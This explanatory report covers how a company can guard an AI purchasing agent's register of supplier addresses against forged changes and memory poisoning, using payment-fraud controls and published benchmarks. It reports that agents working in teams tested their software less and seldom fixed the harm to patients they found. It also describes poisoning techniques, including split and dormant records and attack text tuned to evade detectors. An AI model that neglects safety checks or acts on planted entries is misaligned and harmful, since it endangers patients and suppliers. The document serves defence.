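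With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team's software caught sepsis cases at a rate about 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's software. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two. The researchers then required each programmer to get a reviewer's approval before finishing a piece of work. They tried giving each programmer a separate reviewer, having programmers review one another, and having the manager review the work. They also told some reviewers to consider the safety of the whole system. None of these arrangements reliably closed the gap.

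Judging by the transcripts, one reason may be that agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix the problem when they did discover it. These three behaviors accounted for most of the gap on the sepsis task, but less of the gap on a second task, in which the agents built a news recommender.

Naming one programmer agent as safety lead worked better. The lead was responsible for the safety of the whole system and could edit any file to protect it. Across the five models, teams with a safety lead caught about 26 percentage points more sepsis cases than ordinary teams, a slightly larger gain than from using a single agent. The effect varied between models, and the most reliable arrangement combined the lead with a written safety specification.

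Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and their study had no attacker or destination records. Still, it is evidence against assuming that an added reviewing agent will take responsibility. Suppose one agent checks that the change form is complete and another checks that the address works. A false address could pass both checks without either agent checking whether it belongs to Calder. One reviewer should be explicitly assigned to check that.

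The tea company shouldn't copy the lead's power to edit any file, though, because restricted editing is meant to stop the same reviewer from both changing the register and approving changes to it. The reviewer only needs to be able to reject a change or send it to a person.

### Fixed code as the second approver

Ordinary program code can't be persuaded by an email, because it only compares values. It can also apply the same rules to every change. For a change to Calder's endpoint, the code could require that:

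- **Different people acted.** The person who entered the change is not the person approving it, and the agent is neither of them.
- **The callback took place.** The phone system's log contains a call made after the request arrived, to a number that was in the register before it.
- **The addresses match.** The address Calder gave on the phone is identical to the proposed one, character for character.
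- **The domain is the same.** `orders2.calder.example` passes because it belongs to Calder's existing domain. `orders-calder.example` fails because it is a separate domain that somebody else could have registered.
- **The contact is old enough.** Nobody has changed Calder's contact details in the last 90 days.

None of these rules can prove that the bookkeeper told the truth, and they will reject some honest changes. If Calder changes its name and moves to a new domain, the code should refuse the change and send it to a person. It shouldn't have a general exception for suppliers with a good explanation, because criminals can write one too.

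Rivas and colleagues suggest that a service checking transactions against preset policies might have prevented the Bybit theft. One policy could have let the cold wallet send funds only to Bybit's own online wallet. Another could have rejected any transaction with a 1 in the critical field, though the legitimate transaction in January would have needed an exception. Such rules are therefore easiest to write when a company keeps its normal operations simple.

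The check also has to happen before the change can take effect. At Bybit, the attackers submitted the signed transaction themselves, because the wallet accepted it from anyone who had the three signatures. A checking service that raised an alarm afterward would have been too late. It would have had to inspect the transaction before the executives signed, or hold one of the required signatures. Likewise, the tea company's register should not activate an address until the code has approved it, even if a manager has already approved it.

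Code is the best of the three at exact comparisons, so it should run on every change. A person should then approve whatever still needs judgment. A model can usefully serve as an additional reviewer with the power to stop a change, but its approval shouldn't replace the person's until there is better evidence on forged addresses. The main drawback is delay. For a signed notice that keeps Calder's existing domain, the company might count the signature check as the first approval and the code as the second, but it would then rely heavily on Calder to keep its signing key safe.

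### What the approver has to see

An approver needs enough information to reach a different conclusion from the agent's. Suppose the forged email asks the tea company to move Calder's orders to `orders-calder.example`. The purchasing manager's screen might look like this:

| Item | What the screen shows | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Old value | `orders.calder.example`, in use since March 12 | Register |
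| New value | `orders-calder.example`, a different domain | The pending entry that would become active |
| Source of the request | Email received December 4, with no valid signature | Mail server and signature check |
| Result of the callback | Calder's technical contact says the address has not changed | Call record, with the number dialed and where it came from |

The manager could miss the hyphen in the second line, so the software should point out the domain change in words. The fourth line alone gives the manager enough information to decide.

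The agent should not be able to write to this screen. An agent that believed the email would write a sincere and convincing summary, perhaps saying that Calder has completed a planned move. A manager who read that first would start the review with the same mistaken belief. The company can keep the summary on another page, labeled as written by the agent.

The software also has to ensure that the address the manager approves is the one that takes effect. It can compute a fingerprint of the pending entry, display the entry, and record the manager's approval with that fingerprint. The register then activates the entry only if its fingerprint still matches. This prevents an entry edited after approval from taking effect, but it doesn't protect against a falsified display like the one at Bybit, where the signers saw one transaction and signed another.

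The manager needs a second display that doesn't depend on the first. An app on the manager's phone could read the pending entry directly from the register and show the address in plain text. The app and the office screen should not load their code from the same server, because an attacker who controls that server could falsify both. The phone must also show something a person can understand, since Bybit's signers may have been shown the true transaction in a form they couldn't read.

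If the company requires a callback and the record of it is missing, the software shouldn't offer the manager an approve button.

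## Delaying the first use of a new destination

A false address can pass a callback and two approvals if the criminal has taken over the supplier's phone line, or if staff skip a step. A change-freeze window is a set period, starting when someone requests or enters a change, during which nobody can use the new destination. If the tea company has a window of three business days and approves a new bank account for Calder on Monday, the purchasing agent can't pay into it before Thursday. The wait helps only if somebody who could recognize the fraud hears about the change before Thursday.

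### Waiting periods in payments

Accounts-payable departments have no industry standard for how long to hold payments after a supplier changes its bank details, according to an expert in the Institute of Finance & Management's *Vendor Banking Change* (2025) who was asked about a 30-day hold. The Association for Financial Professionals (AFP) advises that allowing more time before a payment can help prevent fraud, but it did not include a waiting period among the measures against business email compromise (BEC) that it asked treasury staff to rate. Oracle (2025) recommends that main contractors using Textura, its payment service for construction firms, turn on a hold that applies whenever a subcontractor changes its bank details.

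Amazon makes sellers wait three days before it sends payouts to a new bank account. Connor_Amazon explains in *Setting Up Your Amazon Seller Bank Account* that no transfers can start during this time, and advises against changing accounts within three days of a scheduled payout. Amazon's notice to the seller gives the length of the hold and asks anyone who did not request the change to contact support. Seller_jLJyfnHVo4GTB reproduces that notice in *Disbursement on hold since bank changed* and complains that the money had still not arrived on the fourth day.

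In the United States, a test payment can also delay the first real payment. A company that sends a prenote, the zero-dollar test of an account, must do so at least three banking days before the first real payment, according to Amegy Bank's *ACH Origination Guide and Cutoff Times*. If no response has come by the end of the third day, the company may pay, even though nobody has asked the supplier anything. The payment service BILL sends one cent to a new account within two business days, but BILL's *Update or inactivate a vendor's bank information* explains that staff can schedule payments before the cent arrives.

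British banks can delay a payment until the end of the fourth business day after they receive the order. The rule took effect on October 30, 2024, and applies only if the bank has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer has committed fraud. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) sets several limits:

- The bank must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day. An unusual payment is not necessarily a suspicious one.
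- The bank may use the delay only to contact the payer or others who can help, such as the police or the receiving bank. It must release the payment as soon as it has established that it should.
- It must tell the payer about the delay and the reason, unless it suspects the payer or the law forbids it.
- It must cover interest and charges that result from the delay, but not wider losses.

Larger businesses can also agree with their bank that the rule won't apply to them. Even where it does apply, it might not have stopped a payment like Ocala's, which matched a genuine invoice and may have given the bank no grounds for suspicion. A fixed waiting period after every change of account doesn't require grounds for suspicion.

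Banks in Singapore delay both large transfers and payments to new payees. Since October 15, 2025, major banks have held or rejected transfers when more than half of a balance of at least S$50,000 leaves an account within 24 hours. OCBC's *Safety and Security* describes the 24-hour hold as time for the customer to cancel, and customers cannot opt out. Some banks have since added a 12-hour wait for every new payee. Fintech News Singapore reported that DBS introduced this wait on March 7, 2026, and Standard Chartered's *New security measures for your digital banking transactions* gives September 13 as that bank's start date. Both banks also delay changes to a customer's contact details and keep sending alerts and one-time passwords to the old contact until the change takes effect.

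Some cryptocurrency exchanges let customers restrict withdrawals to a list of saved addresses, and hold each new address for a day or more before it can receive funds. This delay is especially valuable because nobody can simply recall a transfer once the blockchain has recorded it. Bybit's wallet had no such delay when the attackers replaced the address of the program that held its rules. With a 24-hour wait and an alert about the pending change, Bybit might have caught the substitution before it lost anything.

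### What the figures from Singapore can show

There is no published estimate of how much fraud any of these rules prevents. Chua (2026) reported in *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* that scam losses in Singapore fell to S$410.6 million in that period, from more than S$500 million a year earlier. The 24-hour holds were in force throughout that half-year, but DBS's 12-hour wait began partway through it and Standard Chartered's came later. Police and banks were also running other programs, so the fall can't be credited to the holds.

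The evidence for warnings is somewhat better. In September and October 2026, police and four banks sent more than 27,000 text alerts to over 15,000 customers. AsiaOne's *Over 900 scam attempts disrupted by police, banks* (2026) reports that the operation prevented potential losses of more than S$35 million. The operation disrupted about six attempts for every 100 customers alerted, but that rate doesn't show how many of those customers would have stopped without a message, or what a waiting period would have added.

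Chua also reports that eight in ten victims in Singapore handed over the money voluntarily. Such a customer may read the alert, still believe the criminal and let the hold run out. British banks told the Financial Conduct Authority that a payer who trusts the fraudster may also pay through another bank. The tea company is better placed because it can notify Calder, whom the criminal has not deceived.

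### Why a silent delay catches little

Suppose that on November 5 a forged email leads the tea company to change the bank account it has on file for Calder. The company waits seven days before it allows payments to the new account, but tells nobody outside the company. The hold ends on November 12, and the company pays Calder's next invoice to the criminal when it falls due on December 3. Calder has no reason to complain before then. Ocala's record changed about a month before the payment, so a silent seven-day hold would have expired before that payment too.

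The one use of a silent delay is to leave more time for a callback or a review. Criminals who have taken over a supplier's mailbox may wait until a large payment is about to go out before they ask to change the bank account, according to the Washington State Auditor's Office's *Are your ACH internal controls strong enough to protect you from fraudsters?* (2022). A hold forces them to ask earlier. But they can adapt by changing the contact details first and the bank account only months later, as the same office warns.

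If a notice is sent without a hold, a payment may leave before the recipient reads the notice and objects. When a company edits a supplier's bank details in BILL, the service emails the supplier, shows it the old and new accounts, and lets it report that it did not request the change. But BILL's *Confirm manual vendor bank change* states that the company can schedule payments without that confirmation.

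The two measures work together if the company notifies the old contact when the window opens and an objection stops the change. A simple model gives a sense of how long the window should be. Suppose the supplier will eventually object to every false change, and is equally likely to do so in any hour after the notice, provided it hasn't already. If *h* is the length of the hold and *m* is the average time until an objection, then

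P(objection arrives in time) = 1 − exp(−h/m)

The table applies this formula to some of the holds above. The average times are assumptions, since nobody has measured them.

| Length of hold | Average objection after 4 hours | After 2 days | After 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 95% | 22% | 5% |
| 24 hours | 99.8% | 39% | 10% |
| 3 days | Nearly 100% | 78% | 26% |
| 7 days | Nearly 100% | 97% | 50% |
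| 30 days | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% | 95% |

To catch 95% of false changes, the hold has to last about three times as long as an objection takes to arrive on average. Twelve hours may be enough for a customer who gets a text message from the bank, but it is far too short for a small supplier whose bookkeeper comes in twice a week. If objections took ten days on average, even the 30 days suggested to IOFM would miss one false change in twenty. The tea company can usually gain more by sending a clearer notice to two people at Calder than by adding days to the hold.

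The model assumes that everybody objects eventually, which is optimistic. If a hacker deletes the notice or the bookkeeper never opens it, no length of hold will help. If three notices in ten go unread and the other recipients take two days on average to object, a seven-day hold catches 0.7 × 97%, or about 68%, of fraudulent changes, and no hold can catch more than 70%. For important destinations, the company should therefore require Calder to confirm the change before the hold can end. If Calder doesn't answer, the new address stays inactive.

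### Waiting before installing new software

Programmers use a similar delay to protect against malicious software updates. Much software depends on packages, which are pieces of code that other people publish and update. An attacker who takes over a package author's account can publish a malicious version, and thousands of computers may install it automatically. Users of pnpm, a program that installs JavaScript packages, can set `minimumReleaseAge` to a number of minutes, and pnpm won't install any version newer than that.

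The security engineer William Woodruff examined ten similar attacks in a November 2025 essay, *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*. In eight of them, somebody found the malicious release in less than a week, so a seven-day wait would have protected users. A 14-day wait would have protected them from all but one, a back door in the compression tool xz that went unnoticed for about five weeks in early 2024. The sample is small, and it can't include attacks that nobody has found yet, so the true success rate of waiting is probably somewhat lower.

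These results are much better than a silent delay would achieve in a payment office, because other people examine the package while the user waits. Security companies scan new releases and compete to report malicious ones first. Nobody outside the tea company looks at Calder's entry in its register. For a delay to help, the company would have to notify Calder so that someone outside could check the entry.

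Some of an agent's destinations are public, however. A tool server that thousands of companies use is more like a software package than a supplier's bank account. If its published address changes, other users or a security company may discover any problem with the new one first. A silent wait of a week is therefore reasonable, particularly if the agent doesn't urgently need the tool. The week should start when the new address became public, not when the agent first read about it.

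### Counting time or counting uses

An agent can edit a record and use it within a minute, while a payment office happens to have more time between the two steps. A waiting period before first use restores some of that time. Ordinary code has to enforce the wait, and the register's lookup code can do this by storing the earliest time an address may be used and blocking it until then.

The company could count uses instead of hours. A new endpoint might become fully trusted after ten orders, for example, with a person reviewing each one. This looks attractive for an agent because its working pace varies so much: three days might cover no payments to Calder or fifty requests to a busy tool server. But counting uses has two serious weaknesses:

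- **An attacker may be able to use up the count.** If emails can prompt the agent to place small orders, ten emails might complete the trial period in a few minutes.
- **Success proves little.** An attacker who intercepts Calder's orders and passes them on will produce ten successful deliveries.

Measuring the delay in clock time suits objections better than counting uses, because Calder's staff need hours or days to read a notice, however quickly the agent works. The company should count only business hours, so that a change entered on Friday evening doesn't take effect before anyone at Calder has seen it. Counting uses still helps when the agent seldom uses a destination. A three-day window on Calder's bank account will usually close long before the next monthly payment, so the company can also require a person to check the first payment to the new account, however long ago the change was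 made.

The waiting period should start when the notice goes out. An agent may have stored a planted address months before anybody proposes adding it to the register, so Calder may not have had a chance to object even if the agent's note is old.

Any edit to the new address should restart the waiting period as well as cancel earlier approvals. At Standard Chartered, a second request to raise a transfer limit replaces the first and starts another 12-hour wait. But if anyone can restart the wait, a criminal can send a new request every day and keep a genuine change from taking effect. So in the tea company's register, only an edit that has passed the callback and both approvals should replace a pending one.

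If Calder has a signing key, its software could answer the notice in seconds, so a one-hour window might be enough. The answer should come from a program that compares the proposed address with Calder's own settings, not from an agent that reads Calder's mail.

### What to use while waiting

The agent may need to pay Calder or order cartons before the window closes. The company could follow any of three main rules in the meantime, each of which has a precedent in payments.

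During the delay, the company's best default for Calder is to keep using the old destination, just as Standard Chartered's customers can still pay their existing payees during the 12 hours. If the request is forged, money and orders continue to go to the right place. If it is genuine, Calder can often keep its old account or server running for a few days, and the company can ask for that in the supply contract. This approach fails if the old destination has already closed or an attacker controls it.

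One option is to stop all payments or orders during the hold, as Amazon does when it suspends all of a seller's payouts. This usually wouldn't delay a monthly payment to Calder. If changes happen on random days, a three-day hold will cover a payment date only about one time in ten, and the payment will then be at most three days late. At three orders a week, a three-day stop on the ordering endpoint would delay one or two orders on average, which could matter if the company keeps little stock.

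**A new destination can be used with a cap.** Resourceful Finance Pro's *Security best practices your A/P staff needs to follow* passes on a suggestion for paying suppliers that changed their payment details in the last 90 days. Staff review any payment above a threshold, such as $5,000 or $10,000, and phone the supplier promptly after paying to confirm the money arrived. The cap limits how much the company can lose on one payment. A criminal could still collect several small payments, so the cap should apply to the total over the whole period.

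A cap on money doesn't work as well for data, because Calder's first order to a false endpoint would disclose the agreed prices, a delivery address and the access key. A cap for an endpoint has to limit the content of each request. The lookup code could send a test order for an invented product, with a temporary key that works nowhere else. This would show whether the new server responds without giving an attacker much of value, but it wouldn't get any cartons delivered.

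Sometimes the company can use another route. Spalding University's *Changes to Direct Deposit Information* allows the payroll office to pay an employee's next salary by paper check after a bank change. Similarly, the tea company could phone Calder's sales desk with an urgent order, using the number in the register. This works for a few orders a week, but not for an agent that sends a request every minute.

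The choices for Calder might look like this:

| Destination | Rule during the window | If the old destination has closed |
|---|---|---|
| Bank account | Pay the old account | Hold the invoice |
| Ordering endpoint | Send orders to the old address | Order by phone |
| Shared tool server | Keep the old address | Do without the tool, or use a substitute already in the register |

### When the old address is the dangerous one

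Now suppose an attacker has broken into Calder's old ordering server and is copying every order. Calder sets up a clean server and asks its customers to switch at once. Under the default rule, the tea company would keep sending orders to the old server for three more days. At three orders a week, the attacker would get one or two more sets of prices and delivery addresses, and would also see any new access key the company sent.

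Programmers face the same difficulty when they delay installing new package versions, because a new version sometimes fixes a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. GitHub's Dependabot, which proposes updates to software projects, exempts security updates from its waiting period. It identifies them from a database of known vulnerabilities, so a package author can't skip the wait just by writing "urgent security fix" in the release notes.

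A criminal can email the tea company, claiming that Calder's old server has been hacked and that orders must go to a new address immediately. The email might be identical to a genuine one, so neither the agent nor the manager can use its urgency to judge whether it is real. But the company can treat the request to stop using the old address differently from the request to start using the new one.

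Stopping the use of a destination is fairly safe. DBS's *Cooling Period for selected digibank transactions* shows the same distinction in banking: an increase in a transfer limit takes effect after 12 hours, while a decrease takes effect immediately. The tea company can suspend the old endpoint after an unconfirmed warning and order by phone until someone reaches Calder. A false warning would cause some inconvenience, but it wouldn't send any orders to the attacker.

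A criminal could exploit that inconvenience by sending repeated warnings, hoping that a frustrated manager would accept the new address. The suspension should therefore last at most one working day unless someone at Calder confirms the problem, and a second unconfirmed warning in the same week shouldn't trigger another suspension. An employee can always extend the suspension, but the agent should not be able to lift it.

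Using the new address before the delay ends requires stronger proof than usual, because the company gives up time in which Calder could object. DBS similarly requires customers who urgently need to transfer more than their current limit to go to a branch in person. They must prove who they are, however alarming their reason for the transfer.

The easiest solution is to prepare a second address in advance. Amazon lets sellers register several bank accounts. Each goes through a three-day hold when it is added, and the seller can then switch between them without another wait. When Calder first becomes a supplier, it could likewise enroll a backup ordering endpoint on a different host with separate login details. The tea company would confirm and approve that address, and the waiting period would end long before anyone needed it. In an emergency, switching to it would require only a call to Calder's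 technical contact.

Without a backup, the company could allow an exception if all of these conditions hold:

1. Calder signs the new address with its recovery key, which it keeps offline and away from the hacked server.
2. A named person at Calder confirms the address when the company calls a number that has been in the register for at least 90 days.
3. Two people at the tea company approve the exception, and neither of them received the original request.
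4. The new address gets a new access key and a limit of, say, three orders. The permission expires after two working days unless the company completes the normal process.

The code that enforces these conditions shouldn't read the reason given for the request. An attacker who has only Calder's mailbox fails the first two conditions, however urgent the email sounds. If Calder has no recovery key, the company should keep ordering by phone until the window ends.

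The attacker on the old server may also be able to read notices sent to Calder. If Calder really does ask to change its address, the attacker could object and keep receiving the orders. The company should therefore never treat an objection as proof that the old address is safe. When it receives one, it should suspend both addresses until a person has spoken to Calder.

| What the company knows | Old address | New address |
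|---|---|---|
| An unconfirmed email claims that the old server was hacked | Suspended for up to one working day | Refused |
| Calder's named contact confirms the break-in by phone | Suspended | Refused until the window closes |
| Calder confirms, and the new address is an enrolled backup | Suspended | Active at once |
| All four emergency conditions hold | Suspended | Active for up to three orders |
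| One contact at Calder confirms the move and another objects | Suspended | Refused until a person resolves the dispute |

The worst case is an attacker who has Calder's mailbox, recovery key and phone line. The company then has no independent way to verify Calder's identity remotely, so someone has to visit Calder or meet a person they already know before the agent sends another order.

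## Detecting a false record and undoing its effects

If the callback and both approvals fail and Calder's staff never read the notice, a false address becomes active and the tea company has to discover it some other way. One way is anomaly detection, which flags changes or transactions that depart from an established pattern. It can keep working after a record has taken effect, and it can catch cases in which nobody requested a change, such as when somebody else buys a trusted domain.

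### What payment monitoring looks for

Suppliers change banks all the time, and large payments are common, so neither means much alone. Monitoring software therefore looks for telling combinations and for details that don't fit the supplier:

- **A bank change shortly before a large payment.** A criminal who reads a supplier's mail knows when a big invoice is due. A company might review every payment over $10,000 to an account that changed in the last 30 days. Ocala paid about a month after its record changed, so a window that short might just have missed it.
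- **One account for two suppliers.** Criminals need bank accounts to receive the money, and they may use one account for several frauds. Two honest suppliers might also share an account because they have the same owner.
- **A new country.** A local carton maker rarely has a reason to start collecting its money abroad.
- **A contact change followed by a bank change.** This is the order a criminal would choose to defeat the callback.

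A bank is better placed than a company to notice that several frauds use the same account, because it sees payments from many victims. In March 2025, the FBI had an account frozen after a home buyer in Missouri sent it more than $1.3 million. In April, a city government in Oregon wired over $6 million to the same account. The receiving bank already knew about the account, so it asked the city's bank whether the instructions were valid, and the city's bank recalled the wire.

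People still do much of the detecting. AFP lists supplier notices and bank alerts among the most common triggers, and says internal reviews often support them. In one case, an employee questioned an invoice that gave an old company location and named someone who no longer worked there, which exposed a wider fraud attempt. None of the four signals above would have flagged that invoice. Only 17% of the organizations in AFP's survey use AI against payments fraud.

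### The 2026 rules for US bank transfers

Nacha writes the rules for ACH, the network that US companies commonly use for payroll and supplier payments. Since June 19, 2026, its new fraud-monitoring rules have applied to every business that sends ACH payments and every bank that sends or receives them, according to ePayResources' *Payments Industry News*. A first phase, which began on March 20, covered all sending banks, businesses that had sent more than about 6 million payments in 2023, and banks that had received more than about 10 million that year. About 175 receiving institutions met the 10 million threshold, and they handled roughly 70% of the volume, according to American Banker's *New Nacha fraud rules to take effect in 2026*.

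The rules introduce the term "False Pretenses" for a payment that someone obtains by misrepresenting their identity, their authority to act for another person, or the ownership of the receiving account. This definition covers supplier bank-detail fraud but not the sale of fake or shoddy goods.

Each business must have procedures "reasonably intended to identify" suspect payments and must review those procedures at least once a year. It can exempt very low-risk payments, but it must do some monitoring. Nacha doesn't specify which signals to look for. It also doesn't require a check before a payment goes out, although it says monitoring has the best chance of preventing fraud at that point. A company could therefore comply and still find the fraud after the money has gone. Nacha suggests that businesses use controls on changes to payment information, so the tea company's callback and approvals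 could form part of its procedures.

Receiving banks have had to change more, because they traditionally played a passive role, as American Banker notes. Nacha gives them several warning signs:

- a business payment into a consumer's account
- an amount that is unusually large for the account
- a run of similar payments within a short time
- any of these in a new or dormant account

A bank that suspects a payment can delay the customer's access to the money while it investigates, or send the money back.

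Nacha expects less fraud and better recovery but doesn't estimate either, and AFP's survey doesn't measure the share of fraudulent payments that monitoring catches. The case for payment monitoring rests on examples such as the Oregon wire and on the plausibility of the signals.

### Signals for an agent

The tea company can look for similar patterns in its register.

| Signal in payments | Equivalent for an agent | Possible innocent explanation |
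|---|---|---|
| Bank change shortly before a large payment | Endpoint change shortly before an unusually large order, or before the first request containing customer data | The supplier moved its system in a busy season |
| One account for two suppliers | One domain or signing key for two unrelated suppliers | Both use the same ordering platform |
| New country | New domain, new domain owner or new signing key | The supplier changed its name |
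| Contact change followed by bank change | Change of technical contact or recovery key, followed by a change of endpoint | A new manager reorganized the system |

An agent also produces signals that a payment office doesn't. If it tries to contact an address that isn't in the register, the software should block the request and raise an alarm, because the address may have come from a poisoned note. Ordinary code can also search the agent's memory for web addresses and compare them with the register. This search would flag a note that Calder takes orders at `orders-calder.example`, because the register lists `orders.calder.example`. Dash and colleagues recommend this general approach of checking stored entries against what the agent may store, do and contact, rather than against a list of known attacks.

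If an attacker is copying the tea company's orders and passing them on, the orders now reach Calder from the attacker's server, which the tea company can't see. Calder could notice the change if it records where each customer's orders normally come from. The tea company could ask for this check in the supply contract.

Because an agent can send many requests before anyone reads an alarm, the software should suspend a suspicious destination immediately and let a person decide whether to restore it. The software also needs a trustworthy history to compare against. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026), which proposes a way to repair poisoned memory, assumes that only a small fraction of the stored records are malicious. That assumption is reasonable for a well-kept register, but less so for the notes of an agent that routinely reads emails from strangers.

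### What detectors catch in agent memory

Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection detectors on MPBench, their benchmark of memory-poisoning attacks. The table separates attacks with recognizable signs, such as a command or a repeated claim, from attacks that look like ordinary information. The second group includes false facts, false accounts of past successes and false steps in a procedure.

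| Detector | All attacks caught | Harmless inputs flagged | Attacks with recognizable signs caught | Attacks that look ordinary caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 84.4% | 42.5% |
| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 68.3% | 28.3% |
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 51.7% | 18.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | 28.9% | 10.7% |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model as its guard, did best by a wide margin. Its 42.5% is the more relevant figure for a false endpoint, because one can appear in an ordinary sentence.

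The researchers then retrained or adapted three of the detectors for memory poisoning. PIGuard's detection rate for attacks that look ordinary rose from 18.3% to 46.7%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 0.3% to 5.3% of harmless inputs. PromptArmor got slightly worse, catching 61.6% of all attacks with a false alarm rate of 2.7%. Dash and colleagues conclude that the weakness is structural, because such attacks look like legitimate content.

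### Why a small register is easier to watch

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but the number of false alarms depends on how many harmless entries the detector reads. The share of alarms that are real is

real share = (attacks × catch rate) / (attacks × catch rate + harmless entries × false-alarm rate)

Suppose the tea company's agent writes to memory 10,000 times in a year, and ten of those writes are attacks. With PromptArmor's overall rates, the company can expect to catch 6.8 attacks and get 99.9 false alarms, so about 6% of its alarms are real. If the same ten attacks occur among 200 proposed changes to the register, the company can still expect to catch 6.8 of them, but with only 1.9 false alarms.

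| What the company monitors | Catch rate | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 memory writes | 67.7% | 6.8 | 99.9 | 6% |
| 10,000 memory writes | 42.5% | 4.3 | 99.9 | 4% |
| 200 register changes | 67.7% | 6.8 | 1.9 | 78% |
| 200 register changes | 42.5% | 4.3 | 1.9 | 69% |

Monitoring a small register is therefore a much better use of staff time than monitoring everything the agent remembers, because most register alarms are worth a phone call. An employee who checks the memory alarms will find about 15 false ones for every real one and may stop looking closely, as people do with permission prompts.

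The smaller register doesn't help the detector recognize attacks, though. At the lower catch rate, it still misses almost six of the ten attacks. The company should examine a change more closely when the detector raises an alarm, but still require the callback and the second approval when it doesn't.

These numbers also depend on a generous assumption of ten attacks in 200 changes. With only one attack and the 42.5% catch rate, about 18% of alarms would be real. The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. The published percentages fit a test on about 300 harmless inputs, and if that was the test size, the 1% represents three false alarms and the true rate could plausibly be between 0.2% and 2.9%. Over that range, at the higher catch rate, between 2% and 25% of memory alarms would be real, compared with between 55% and 95% of register alarms, so the register would still do better.

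A detector may be more likely to flag an honest change of address than an ordinary note. Nobody has measured the false-alarm rate for register changes, and it could well be above 1%.

### Entries that look harmless when saved

Some attacks give a detector even less to find. Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *MemPoison*, distinguish three ways to plant false content, and two of their examples involve the address to which a company deploys its software:

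- **A single record.** The attacker writes that the production system has moved to `deploy.attacker.com`.
- **Several records.** On three occasions, the attacker mentions that there are two deployment environments, that the new one responds faster, and that its address is `deploy.attacker.com`. Each statement seems harmless, but together they can lead the agent to use the false address.
- **A dormant record.** The attacker tells the agent to send a hidden copy of the month-end financial report to an outside "audit" address. Nothing happens until somebody asks for that report.

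The researchers tested ten language models with various defenses on 1,227 cases. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent's answer matched the attacker's aim.

| Defense | Single record | Several records | Dormant record |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Filter for unusual entries | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| Preference for reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% |
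| Consistency check when saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Combination of defenses | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The filter for unusual entries, the closest of these defenses to anomaly detection, hardly helped against a single false record. The consistency check did far better against a single record, but it still let through more than a fifth of the attacks split over several records and more than a quarter of the dormant ones. The combination was the strongest defense and reduced the agents' accuracy on ordinary tasks only from 94.4% to 93.8%.

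Checking an entry when the agent uses it can help, because the context is known by then. *When Agents Remember Too Much* proposes screening each entry as the software retrieves it, along with a stricter policy on what the agent may save. The paper reports that successful attacks fell sharply. But a screen that checks entries one at a time could still miss statements that are harmful only in combination.

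Destinations are easier to check than most false content because the attacker has to supply an address at some point. In the three-part example, the last statement contains the address, so code that compares addresses with the register would flag that statement without interpreting the other two. An attacker could split the address across several notes, and the agent might piece it together, but it couldn't use the result if its tools accept only registered destinations.

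Attackers can also adapt their wording to the defense. In Yang and colleagues' tests on the memory system Mem0, optimized attack text made the agent carry out the attack immediately in 10% of runs, down from 21% with the original text, but it affected more than twice as many runs in later sessions. Graphiti and A-MEM showed the same pattern. Someone who watched the agent only when it read the hostile text would have seen fewer problems, even though the attack had become more effective. In a different paper with the same short title, *MemPoison*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that entries designed to survive rewriting kept much of their effect after two common filters.

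### What to do after finding a false record

Suppose Calder's technical contact phones on a Monday to say that the tea company's orders have been arriving from an unfamiliar server. The purchasing manager opens the register and finds that Calder's endpoint changed to `orders-calder.example` 20 days ago. The company should respond in this order:

1. **Stop using the false address.** Any employee can suspend it at once. Somebody should also save a copy of the agent's memory and logs before anyone starts deleting things, because the later steps depend on them.
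2. **Restore the previous value.** The register has kept it, but the manager should confirm with Calder that the old server is still running and safe. If the attacker changed the entry twice, the previous value is false too, so the company needs the last one that somebody confirmed.
3. **List every action since the change.** The list starts when the false address became active, not when Calder phoned. At three orders a week, it will contain eight or nine orders, with everything the agent disclosed in each.
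4. **Recall payments.** If the agent has sent money to a false account, somebody should call the bank as soon as they know of one payment, while a colleague completes the list.
5. **Revoke exposed credentials.** Calder cancels the old access key immediately. The company should install the new key only after restoring the address, or the next order would send that to the attacker as well.
6. **Search for copies of the false entry.** Otherwise the agent may propose the same change again next month.

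The list in step 3 should include what the agent received, because the attacker's server could reply to the orders. A reply might have contained a higher price, a new bank account for Calder or an instruction for the agent to remember. Everything the agent learned from that server is suspect, including information about other suppliers.

The company also has to tell Calder and any affected customers which prices and delivery addresses the attacker saw. Customers may then recognize a fraudulent message that uses those details.

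### Finding and removing the copies

An agent that acts on a planted entry often writes new notes that repeat it, so the false address may be in several places by now. The simplest method is to search for the address itself in the agent's memory, summaries, learned procedures and configuration files, and in the memory of any other agent it works with. This search will miss notes that refer to the destination without including the address, such as "use Calder's new system".

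Provenance helps with those. If each entry records its source, the company can find everything that came from the forged email, then everything the agent wrote in sessions that used those entries. *memorywire* (2026) planted 30 hostile entries of five kinds in an agent's memory and compared seven ways of cleaning it. Deleting entries from untrusted sources worked best. It scored 0.64 on a scale that gives zero both to doing nothing and to wiping the whole memory. The score is

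recovery = harmonic mean of (share of hostile entries removed, share of useful memory kept) × resistance to the hostile entries' return

The method failed when a hostile instruction was part of an otherwise genuine entry from a trusted source. No automatic method removed any of these entries while leaving the rest of the memory intact. *memorywire* sets such entries aside for a person to review. At the tea company, one note might contain Calder's minimum order, the name of its sales contact and the false address, and an employee could delete just the address.

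An agent without provenance records needs another method, such as *MemAudit* (2026), which starts from observed harmful behavior. It estimates how much each stored entry contributed to that behavior, looks for entries that don't fit the rest of the memory, and ranks the most suspicious ones for removal. Attacks succeeded much less often after it removed these entries. This could help the company find the note that caused a strange order, but only after the order has gone out.

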